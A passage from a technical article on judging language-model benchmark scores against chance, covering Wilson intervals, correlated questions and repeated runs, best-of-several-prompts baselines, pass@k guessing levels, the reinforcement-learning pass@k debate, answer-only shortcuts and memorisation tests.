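For 59 right out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 49.2% to 68.1%. It includes 50% because, like the 8.9% figure, it allows for errors in both directions. For 60 right, the interval runs from 50.2% to 69.1%.

The choice of confidence interval makes little difference near 50%, but it matters near zero, where the chance levels of many constructed-answer tasks lie. If a model gets none of 20 questions right, the usual normal-approximation interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the true accuracy is certainly zero. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16.1%. That range includes 6.07%, the chance level on NLGraph's easy shortest-path questions, so a score of 0 out of 20 on those questions would not show that a model does worse than choosing a valid path at random.

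Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and also recommends the Wilson interval for right/wrong scores. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. In January 2026, NIST, the American standards institute, announced draft guidance titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Executive Gov, NIST asks evaluators in the draft to report confidence intervals or standard errors.

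### Related questions and repeated runs

These calculations assume that each answer is a separate piece of evidence. That assumption fails for many benchmarks, where several questions come from the same template or are about the same text.

Suppose a true/false test has ten templates with ten variants each, and all variants of a template have the same right answer. A model that guesses once per template and repeats that guess for every variant makes only ten independent guesses. Its expected score is still 50%, but it has about a 38% chance of scoring 60% or more, which takes at least six correct guesses out of ten. If it guessed independently on all 100 questions, that chance would be 2.8%.

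*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how reusing templates affects the variation in scores on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. When a test had 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws of problems. When it had ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

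A formula from survey research predicts roughly how much the standard deviation grows. With V questions from each source, it is multiplied by

√(1 + (V − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures how alike the results from one source are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different sources and 1 if they are identical. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the GSM-Symbolic templates. Ten variants per template then multiply the standard deviation by 2.77, which makes 100 such problems worth about 13 unrelated ones. The measured increase was larger still, partly because the comparison test used up much of the supply of templates.

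The effect is much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories, where ρ was typically 0.034. Qiu estimates that 40 tasks from two repositories give about as much information as 26 tasks picked at random. Evaluators can try to correct for related questions by resampling whole sources, but this works badly with few sources. With only two repositories, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. To address this, Qiu proposes estimating ρ from other models' earlier results.

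Asking the same question repeatedly causes a similar problem. Five runs of a 20-question test give 100 answers to only 20 questions. According to a post on Indeed's engineering blog, k runs per question multiply the width of a confidence interval by √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k), where ρ now measures how alike the runs are. If ρ is 0.5, five runs narrow the interval by 23%, and no number of runs can narrow it by more than 29%.

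The post recommends estimating uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws questions from the test, and keeping all the runs of a question together. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. The two recommendations are compatible, since Indeed's simulations used 100 to 400 questions.

Treating runs as independent can make confidence intervals far too narrow. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests models in strategic games, with repeated trials that share a prompt and a game. Intervals that accounted for the shared prompts and games were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals, which assume independent trials. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (2026), Buran and Čadek also found more variation between repeated evaluations than the binomial distribution predicts, on the AIME 2025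 mathematics competition and on Toolathlon, a test for AI agents.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Enough repeated runs can determine accuracy on the fixed set almost exactly, but accuracy on the wider population remains uncertain however often the model answers the same questions.

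### The best of several tries

Evaluators often try several prompts and report the best result, which can only be compared fairly with the best of several guessers. A coin-flipper scores below 59 on 100 true/false questions with probability 0.956. Ten independent coin-flippers all score below 59 with probability 0.956^10, or 0.64, so the probability that at least one reaches 59 is about 0.36.

| Right answers out of 100 | One guesser | Best of ten guessers |
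|---|---|---|
| 55 or more | 18.4% | 86.9% |
| 58 or more | 6.7% | 49.8% |
| 59 or more | 4.4% | 36.4% |
| 60 or more | 2.8% | 25.1% |
| 64 or more | 0.3% | 3.3% |

The best of ten prompts would have to get 64 right, instead of 59, to pass a 5% test.

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, turned this idea into a baseline, the expected score of the best of t random guessers. Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets k or fewer right. All t guessers get k or fewer right with probability F(k)^t, so the best of them gets exactly k right with probability F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t. The maximum random baseline is the average of the best score, divided by the number of questions:

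(1/n) × Σ k × [F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t], summed over k from 0 to n,

where F(−1) is 0. With t = 1, this is the ordinary chance level. For 100 true/false questions and t = 10, Yauney and Mimno give 57.5%, and working the formula through gives 57.7%. The table shows how the baseline depends on the length of the test.

| True/false questions | One guesser | Best of 10 | Best of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 61% | 69% |
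| 100 | 50% | 58% | 64% |
| 200 | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 52% | 54% |

Yauney and Mimno tested six small language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They quantized the models, storing each parameter at a lower precision of 4 bits. The models answered 16 sets of 32 to 200 multiple-choice questions, with one, two or four worked examples in the prompt. For each combination of model, question set and number of examples, Yauney and Mimno tried up to 200 random selections of examples and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy.

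In 255 of the 288 combinations, the best prompt beat the ordinary chance level. In 56 of those 255, or 22%, it did not beat the maximum random baseline. For unquantized models the figure was 16%. Four of the 16 tasks, including one on identifying languages and one on spotting logical fallacies, accounted for 44 of the 56 cases.

The baseline is an average, so beating it is weak evidence of skill. In the first table, the best of ten guessers gets 58 or more right about half the time, and 58% is already above the baseline. Some of the 199 results that passed could therefore still be luck. Yauney and Mimno also give a stricter check, the probability that the best of t guessers does at least as well as the model. For a model with k right answers, this is 1 − F(k − 1)^t, the same calculation that gave 36%.

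The baseline is probably too strict in another respect. It assumes t independent guessers, but prompts that differ only in their worked examples tend to produce similar answers, as the results show. The best of 200 independent guessers would almost always beat the average for one guesser, yet the best prompt failed to do so in 33 of the 288 combinations. If 200 prompts behave like a much smaller number of separate tries, luck raises the best score by less than the formula predicts.

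The maximum random baseline helped predict which results would hold up on new questions. Yauney and Mimno set aside a quarter of the questions in each task, chose the best prompt on the rest, and scored it on the questions they had set aside. Chosen prompts that had beaten the ordinary chance level were also above chance on the new questions 81% of the time, compared with 92% for those that had beaten the maximum random baseline. But the maximum random baseline also rejected 21% of the prompts that were above chance on the new questions, while the ordinary one rejected 2%.

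Luck matters less when models are stronger and evaluators try fewer prompts. Yauney and Mimno also re-examined two published studies. In one, which used ten prompts per task, only 3.3% of above-chance results on one set of tasks and 6.0% on another failed to beat the stronger baseline.

Readers can apply this correction only if they know how many prompts were tried. In a random sample of 20 conference papers from 2023, Yauney and Mimno found three that openly reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of prompts tried.

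Selecting subjects can also make guessing look like skill. A model that guesses on every MMLU question would score significantly above chance in about three of the 57 subjects if each were tested separately at the 5% level. Reporting only those three would make the model seem knowledgeable in them. Testing the chosen prompt or subject once on fresh questions removes the problem, because luck on those questions can't have affected the choice.

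### Chance when a model has many attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Researchers use it when something outside the model, such as a program that tests code, can identify a correct attempt. They also use it to study which problems a model could solve at all.

A guesser fails all k attempts with probability (1 − c)^k if the attempts are independent. The chance level for pass@k is therefore

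1 − (1 − c)^k.

| Possible answers | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 94.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 28.8% | 96.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

The last row applies to AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. One random guess, with every number equally likely, has a 0.1% chance of being right, but someone who made 1,000 such guesses per problem would solve 63% of the problems on average.

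Researchers usually estimate pass@k for a problem by generating n samples and calculating the probability that k of them, drawn at random, include at least one correct answer. *Guided-RLVR* (2026), which presents a method for training models on problems with checkable answers, uses this estimate with 128 samples and k = 128 on AIME's 30 problems. Since k equals the number of samples, a problem counts as solved if any of the 128 answers is right. Picking each answer at random from 0 to 999 would solve 12% of the problems on average, or between three and four of the 30.

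### Guessing the commonest answers

A guesser can do better than this by never repeating an answer and by starting with the most likely ones. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, built such a baseline for MATH, a set of competition problems. They used the k most common answers to the training problems as guesses for every test problem, without reading the test problems. This is the constant-answer baseline extended to k attempts.

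They compared the guesses with 1,000 answers per problem from several language models on 128 test problems. They also tried a mixture, in which the first few answers come from the model and the rest from the list. The results for Llama-3-70B, a large open model from Meta, were:

| Source of the 1,000 answers | Problems with at least one right answer |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B only | 97% |
| 10 from Llama-3-70B, 990 guesses | 91% |
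| Guesses only | 73% |

Llama clearly did more than guess, but 1,000 guesses made without reading the problems solved nearly three quarters of them. Adding ten of Llama's own answers to the guesses closed 18 points of the 24-point gap with Llama. The remaining 6 points amount to about eight problems. Yona and colleagues also calculate a chance-corrected score, using the guesses' result as the chance level. Llama scored 0.89, and the mixture of guesses and Llama's answers scored 0.67.

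All the Pythia models, an older family of small open models, did worse than guessing from a list of common answers. Earlier research had reported that Pythia-160M, one of the smallest, solved 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt but 57% in 10,000 attempts, which looked like hidden ability. Trying 1,000 common answers on each problem solves more than 57%, with a tenth of the attempts.

A model that scores below the guesses could still solve some problems properly, so Yona and colleagues read ten of the correct answers from Pythia-12B, the highest-scoring model that did worse than the guesses. The reasoning was wrong in nine of them. In a problem about two cyclists riding towards each other, the model went from 10 = 4x to x = 5, which happened to be the right number. Ten answers from one model are a small sample, but they are consistent with the model's low score.

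The guesses did even better on questions about facts. Yona and colleagues took 128 questions from EntityQuestions, in which each question asks for one type of fact, and guessed the most common training answers for that type. With enough attempts, the guesses scored higher than the models, which included Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. This baseline does use the question, but only to determine the type of fact.

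Yona and colleagues point out one way the comparison favours the guesses. The k answers in the list are all different, whereas a model often repeats itself, so 1,000 samples may contain far fewer than 1,000 different answers. A method that made the model's answers more varied might beat the guesses by more. Their list also doesn't work directly for long or free-form answers, although they expect a similar problem there. For example, someone asked which land mammal has the longest tail could go through all the land mammals.

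### Pass@k and the effects of reinforcement learning

Companies and researchers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. This usually raises pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt. Researchers disagree about whether the model learns to solve new problems or only becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve. A central question in this dispute is whether success over many attempts shows ability or luck.

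In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models. The trained models were ahead at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

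Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, because a base model gives more varied answers and so is more likely to hit the right one by accident. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that guessing becomes more of a problem in mathematics as k, the number of attempts per problem, grows. At k = 1,024, one of the values they used, guessing uniformly at random from 0 to 999 would solve 64% of AIME problems.

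They give two reasons to think that luck doesn't explain their results. First, they found the same pattern on programming problems, where a program has to pass a set of tests, which is nearly impossible by guessing. Second, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model got right in less than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model solved 25 such problems and had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25 and had at least one for 23. On AIME 2024, the base model had correct reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six.

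These results look very different from the nine wrong solutions out of ten for Pythia-12B, but the two checks measured different things. Yona and colleagues measured how often a correct answer came with correct reasoning, while Yue and colleagues checked whether a problem had at least one properly reasoned solution. A problem with one sound solution and 20 lucky ones passes the second check, which is the right one for finding out what a model can solve at all. Pythia is also much weaker at mathematics than the models Yue and colleagues tested.

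In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter check to far more answers. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the reasoning are correct. Another language model judged the reasoning for each answer several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on this metric at every K up to 1,024, although the base model had caught up when only final answers counted. The difference was small on two easier sets of mathematics problems, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

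The result depends on the judge, whose errors build up over many attempts as lucky guesses do. If 2% of a model's attempts reach the right answer by faulty reasoning and the judge accepts 5% of those, one attempt in 1,000 wrongly counts as a success. Over 1,024 attempts, that would credit the model with 64% of the problems. Such errors would mostly help the base model, which more often reached right answers by faulty reasoning, so they don't explain the trained model's lead. A judge that wrongly rejected the base model's sound solutions could explain it. Wen and colleagues checked some judgments by hand and found the same pattern when they accepted a solution only if every verdict on it was favourable, but they acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes.

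Another remedy is to require that a model solve a problem repeatedly. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Pass@k* that pass@k approaches 100% as k grows on any problem that the model has a nonzero chance of solving. One of their tests is a set of probability problems whose right answers take only 30 different values. The base model solved every problem within 8,192 attempts, but guessing uniformly at random among those 30 values would be expected to solve 99.9% of the problems within 200 attempts.

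Their alternative, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). At k = 1,000, about 99% of the weight falls on success rates below 0.5%. Pass@k at large k therefore depends almost entirely on whether a model ever solves a problem rather than how often it does.

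The ranking of the models changes with the threshold. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the base model solved 14.9% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, and a model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, solved 22.7%. With a threshold of four fifths, the figures were 1.1% and 12.0%.

Cover@τ removes luck only if τ is well above the chance level. On four-option questions, a guesser has a 25% success rate on every question, so its Cover@0.2 is 100%. A high threshold also excludes the real but rare successes that the dispute is about, such as a valid proof that a model finds once in 1,000 attempts.

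The most recent work mostly tries to explain why base models overtake trained ones. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) treats a model as choosing at random among a fixed set of strategies, and training as making the more successful strategies more likely. The probabilities sum to 1, so making one strategy more likely makes others less likely. Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any training that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem.

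Suppose strategy A solves 80% of the problems and strategy B the other 20%. A base model uses A 60% of the time and B 40%, and a trained model uses A 99% of the time:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 56.0% | 99.9% |
| Trained | 79.4% | 81.9% |

At large k, nearly all the remaining failures are on the hardest problems. Liu shows that the base model must eventually overtake the trained one if only strategies with below-average success rates can solve the problems that are hardest for the base model. If a more successful strategy also solves them, the base model may never overtake the trained one.

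The theorem explains the crossing curves, but it doesn't show whether the base model was reasoning. In the theorem, a strategy is anything with some probability of giving the right answer, so strategy B could be a rare valid method or a habit of guessing small whole numbers. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of strategies, which excludes the possibility that training teaches the model a new one. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model can solve without a loss elsewhere, but this holds only to the extent that these assumptions do.

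*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that ordinary training makes models lose the ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally, and presents a method that preserves these rare correct answers. The method improved both pass@1 and the number of problems solved with many attempts. But on mathematics problems, a program that checks only the final answer can't distinguish a rare insight from a lucky guess, so the method may preserve both.

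## Scores above chance that come from shortcuts

If a model beats every blind strategy by more than luck would explain, its answers must depend on something in the input that is related to the right answer. That may be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer without the reasoning the task is meant to require, such as the number of words two texts share in the PASCAL contest. A program that follows a shortcut really does score above chance, and testing it on more questions of the same kind will only confirm that.

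### Chains and cliques in NLGraph

Wang and colleagues suspected that models took a shortcut on NLGraph's connectivity questions by assuming that often-mentioned nodes are connected. One of their examples lists the edges 0–4, 1–3, 1–2, 1–6, 2–5, 2–6, 3–5 and 5–6. The question is whether nodes 4 and 5 are connected. Node 4 appears only once, so a model that counts mentions might correctly answer "no" without tracing any path.

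To test for this, they built two sets of 120 questions in which the shortcut points the wrong way. In the chain questions, the graph consists of separate chains and the two nodes are the ends of the same chain, so a path connects them even though the text mentions each only once. In the clique questions, the graph consists of separate dense clusters and the two nodes are in different clusters, so no path connects them even though the text mentions both often. The results are for text-davinci-003 and date from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models.

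| Prompting method | General questions | Chains (answer always "yes") | Cliques (answer always "no") | Average of chains and cliques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 74.67% | 51.67% | 60.83% | 56.3% |
| Worked examples | 83.33% | 45.00% | 73.33% | 59.2% |
| Chain of thought | 85.33% | 40.83% | 85.00% | 62.9% |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 66.00% | 92.50% | 52.50% | 72.5% |
| Chain of thought, five samples combined | 82.67% | 44.17% | 83.33% | 63.8% |

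With chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy fell from 85.33% on general questions to 40.83% on chains, but barely changed on cliques. Wang and colleagues report a drop of "more than 40% across various settings" and conclude that the model relies on spurious correlations. This 44.5-point drop on chains is the only one larger than 40 percentage points, although three of the drops on chains are larger than 40% of the general score.

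Every question in a set has the same correct answer, so neither score means much by itself. Always answering "yes" would score 100% on chains and 0% on cliques, and always answering "no" would do the reverse. A low score on chains could come from a habit of answering "no". Averaging the two scores removes this effect, because any strategy that ignores the question averages 50%. By this measure, chain-of-thought prompting drops from 85.33% to 62.9%, while zero-shot chain of thought rises from 66.00% to 72.5%.

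The averages also count against the shortcut that Wang and colleagues proposed. A model that only counted mentions would say "yes" more often to cliques than to chains, and would average less than 50%. The model did the opposite with every prompting method. With chain of thought, for example, it said "yes" to 40.83% of the chain questions and 15.00% of the clique questions. The difference was smallest when the model saw the question alone (51.67% and 39.17%), where chance is a possible but unlikely explanation.

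The remaining evidence for the shortcut claim is that, with four of the five methods, the model did worse on graphs where frequent mentions no longer correlated with being connected. Counting mentions may have contributed to this, and a bias towards "no" may have lowered the chain scores. The chains may also be harder, because their ends can be many edges apart, while connected nodes in a random graph are often close together. A model that looked only a few edges ahead and answered "no" if it hadn't reached the goal would do well on general questions, badly on long chains and perfectly on cliques. This is roughly the pattern seen with chain of thought.

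Averages above 50% don't prove that the model found paths either. The chain graphs have few edges and the clique graphs have many, so a model could get every answer right from the length of the edge list alone. Adding questions about the ends of two different chains would have helped, because the text mentions those nodes just as rarely but the right answer is "no".

### A shortcut in small transformers

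Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, ran a test that avoids these problems. They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to decide whether a path leads from one node to another along one-way edges. The training graphs were random, with 24 nodes and 24 edges. Half the questions had a path of one to four edges, and the other half had no path.

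On new graphs of the same kind, the model scored about 80%. It was right about every connected pair and about 60% of the unconnected pairs. Abbe and colleagues then tested it on graphs made up of cycles, where the number of edges at a node doesn't help predict whether a pair is connected. Half the pairs were again connected. Accuracy fell to 50%, even when the connected nodes were only two edges apart, because the model answered "connected" every time.

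A simple rule explains most of this behaviour: the answer is "not connected" if the first node has no outgoing edge or the second has no incoming edge, and "connected" otherwise. This rule scores about 82% on the random graphs, and one of its two conditions held almost every time the model answered "not connected". The rule's "not connected" answers are always correct, since no path can leave a node with no outgoing edge or reach a node with no incoming edge. Its only mistakes are on the roughly 36% of unconnected pairs that meet neither condition. The shortcut is therefore a sound first step towards the solution, but the model seems to have learned little beyond it.

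This evidence is stronger than the chain and clique results because each test set contains both answers, so a preference for one can't raise or lower the score. The distances are also short, so path length is unlikely to be the only reason the model failed.

The training data can determine whether a transformer learns a shortcut. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve connectivity exactly on graphs of diameter up to 3^L, which is 9 for two layers. If many of the training graphs have larger diameters, training instead strengthens a shortcut that predicts two nodes are connected when both have many edges.

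Both studies trained small networks on a single task, so they show that a shortcut can produce a high score on random graphs, but not that large language models rely on one. *Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested larger models and found that training on artificial graph problems carried over fairly well to changes in wording and numbers, but poorly to new kinds of reasoning and real-world tasks.

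### Hiding the question

Researchers have to guess what a shortcut is before they can build questions that defeat it. They can run a partial-input baseline without guessing, by hiding a part of the input that should be necessary and measuring how well a model does with the rest.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied this idea to the kind of task used in the PASCAL contest, deciding whether one text follows from another. Its program received only the second text, called the hypothesis. On six of ten datasets, the program did significantly better than always giving the most common answer, partly because word choice and grammar in the hypotheses were correlated with the correct answers.

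*A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* does the same for multiple-choice questions, using an answer-only baseline for Gopher. The four tests in the table cover everyday knowledge, such as how a story continues (HellaSwag) or how to do a household task (PIQA).

| Test | Chance level | Options only | Question and options | Gap over chance | Gap over options only |
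|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 54.1 | 22.1 |
| PIQA | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 30.5 | 7.3 |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% | 21.1 | 20.3 |
| Social IQa | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 16.9 | 13.9 |

Gopher's gap over chance is larger on PIQA than on WinoGrande, but giving the model the question added only 7.3 points on PIQA, compared with 20.3 on WinoGrande. Always choosing the longest answer, or the most common label in the training data, scored about the same as random guessing, so these simpler rules did not reveal the clues in the options.

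Larger models were also better at using the clues. From the smallest model tested (44 million parameters) to Gopher (280 billion), accuracy on PIQA rose by 17.9 points with the question and 13.0 points without it. Unlike a random baseline, a partial-input baseline therefore has to be measured separately for each model.

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models a few worked examples and the answer options, but not the question. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the models scored significantly higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer letter.

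In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone.

| Test | Chance level | Trained on options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

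MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four. The extra options lowered the chance level from 25% to 10%, but the options-only score, which a model gets without reading the questions, rose by 2 points. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the wrong options, and their style may set them apart from the right ones. A model that scores 45% on MMLU-Pro is 35 points above chance but only 4 points above the options-only score of a small model.

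GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag chosen partly to make the options less revealing. Models that are simply prompted with the options score lower on it than on HellaSwag. But after training, Qwen3-4B scored higher on GoldenSwag than the 87% it got on HellaSwag.

These scores show that the options contain clues, but not that ordinary models use them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model able to use such clues may not do so when it also sees the question.

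Tests with images allow a similar check. *MIRAGE* (2026) removed the images from visual questions and divided each model's accuracy without them by its accuracy with them. This ratio was above one half for every model and benchmark tested, but the calculation doesn't subtract the chance score. On four-option questions, a model that scores 50% with images and guesses at random without them would score about 25% without them, giving a ratio of about one half.

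*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports a much lower blind score on a newer visual benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 53.6% of 522 tasks with the images and other media, and 6.6% without them. Over three blind attempts, it passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 every time. If it had been guessing at random on two-choice questions, it would have passed about nine or ten of those 67 tasks every time. The results therefore show no sign of a group of tasks that the model could reliably solve from the text.

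### Guessing the question from the options

A model that isn't shown the question may still answer correctly by working out what the question probably was. Suppose the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because the list suggests a question about recycling. Guessing the question takes knowledge and inference, though not the inference the test is supposed to measure.

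In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers then sorted 180 of the models' written explanations by strategy. Some relied on shallow clues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more of them recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the question. When a model guessed the question and answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly.

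These figures support the view that models often use inference when they answer correctly without seeing the question. They don't fully establish it, because a model's written explanation may not show how it chose its answer. Balepur and colleagues found that the explanations usually agreed with the answers and mentioned clues planted in the options, but they treat the explanations only as "soft evidence". They also can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training.

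In one example, the researchers exposed a shallow clue by changing one answer option. The hidden question asked which item would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

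*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, February 2026) presents a toolkit that tries to separate shortcuts from inference automatically. Three models see only the answer options, choose an answer and guess the question, and the toolkit takes a majority vote. A language model judges whether the guessed question means the same as the real one. The toolkit reports a shortcut only if the models choose the right answer but fail to guess the question correctly. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of the questions correctly from the options alone, but the toolkit reported shortcuts in only 6%. It reported them in 12% of MMLU and 31% of HellaSwag.

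TruthfulQA's options contain easy clues, despite its low figure. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tested the two-option version with a simple statistical program that can't infer anything about the question. It measures six features of each answer, including its length, hedging words and number of negations. It correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, where guessing would get 50%. Without the count of negations, it got 62.5%. Negations are a clue because a denial is often the right reply to a misconception, but using them requires no knowledge of which beliefs are false.

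The two findings are compatible. A question's options can contain an obvious clue and also make the question itself easy to guess, and BenchMarker reports no shortcut in such cases. Its 6% therefore covers only questions that models answered without guessing the question, and it can leave out others that a shortcut could solve. The judge also makes mistakes, and the best one agreed with human reviewers on 82% of the cases.

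BenchMarker's other results suggest these shortcuts matter less when models see the whole question. Across 12 benchmarks, ten models averaged 73% on the questions with reported shortcuts and 77% on the rest. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 60% and 78%. If the models had relied heavily on the shortcuts, they should have scored higher on the questions that had them, unless those questions were harder in other ways.

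The clues can be removed, but doing so shrinks the test. Namjoo and colleagues cut TruthfulQA from 790 pairs of answers to 476, after which their six features barely separated true answers from false ones. They found even stronger clues in HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can recognise invented answers. The invented answers averaged 11.2 words, while the accurate ones averaged 2.3.

### Memorised answers

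*Measuring AI Reasoning* distinguishes memorising the test questions from a milder problem, in which the model has seen many similar questions but not the ones on the test. A model that has seen three school maths problems of a certain kind may have to reason to solve a fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by completing a familiar pattern.

Hiding the question is a poor test for memorisation because a model may need the question to recall the answer. Balepur and colleagues (2024) therefore kept the question and removed the useful information from the options. They left the options blank, omitted them or replaced all four with the right answer, then asked for the letter of the correct option. Only a model that remembered the letter could do well, and no model scored much higher than it would have by always giving the most common letter. This makes exact memorisation of the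 test unlikely, but a model that remembered only the answer's wording would also have failed.

For constructed-answer tasks, researchers can test for memorization by hiding the end of a problem. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes two such tests, which show a model part of a problem, such as the first 60%, and check whether it completes the text word for word or still gives the right answer. According to *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, exactly completed 54.6% of the problems in the widely used MATH-500 set but almost none of those published after its training data ended.

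The completion test needs its own baseline because the end of a problem is sometimes predictable. *How Much Is Left Matters* gave models the first 80% of each problem from the 2026 AIME competition, which none of them could have seen, and the test still flagged 6.2% as memorised. The test can also miss memorisation. Models made by further training Qwen2.5-Math models showed almost no recall, although the test had flagged many problems as memorised by the originals.

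Finding a question online doesn't show that a model benefits from having seen it. Balepur and colleagues checked whether benchmark questions appeared on the web, and found 47% of those from TruthfulQA and 45% of those from MMLU. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, models did slightly worse on the questions found online than on the others. On MMLU they did better, scoring 85% on the questions found online and 75% on the others, which is what memorisation would produce.

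Removing those questions also left the ranking of the ten models unchanged, which agrees with *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026). Memorisation can therefore make a gap over chance misleading even if it hardly affects which model comes first. To detect memorisation, that study compares each model's accuracy on the original and reworded versions of the same question.

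### What each baseline rules out

The table shows what follows if a model clearly beats each baseline, by more than luck would explain.

| Baseline | What a clear lead rules out | What could still explain the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random guessing | Evenly spread guesses | A preference for the most common answer, clues, memory or reasoning |
| Best constant answer | Every blind strategy | Clues anywhere in the input, memory or reasoning |
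| Options only | The clues that this model found in the options | Clues in the question, memory or reasoning |

A lead over the options-only baseline shows that the question helped, but the size of the lead doesn't show how many answers the model reasoned out. A model that scores 39% from the options alone and 90% with the question may be able to answer many of the guessable questions without guessing. Subtracting 39 points would then understate how many questions it can answer that way.

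A model that has memorised test questions and their answers can score far above all three baselines. If it has memorised the whole test but can't recall the answers from the options alone, it scores close to chance without the questions and 100% with them. A model that works out every answer would get the same scores.

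## Scores at or below chance

A model can score at chance by guessing at random, by giving the same answer every time, or by making systematic mistakes that happen to average out, so a chance-level score alone does not show that it guessed at random.

### Constant answers in NLGraph

When text-davinci-003 saw only the question, it scored exactly 50.00% on NLGraph's cycle questions at all three difficulty levels. The levels had 150 easy, 600 medium and 400 hard questions, and half the graphs at each level contained a cycle. Random guessing would get exactly half of the 150 easy questions right 6.5% of the time, and exactly half of each of the three sets right about once in 12,000 attempts. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50.00% every time. Wang and colleagues don't report the model's answers, but a constant answer is by far the likelier explanation.

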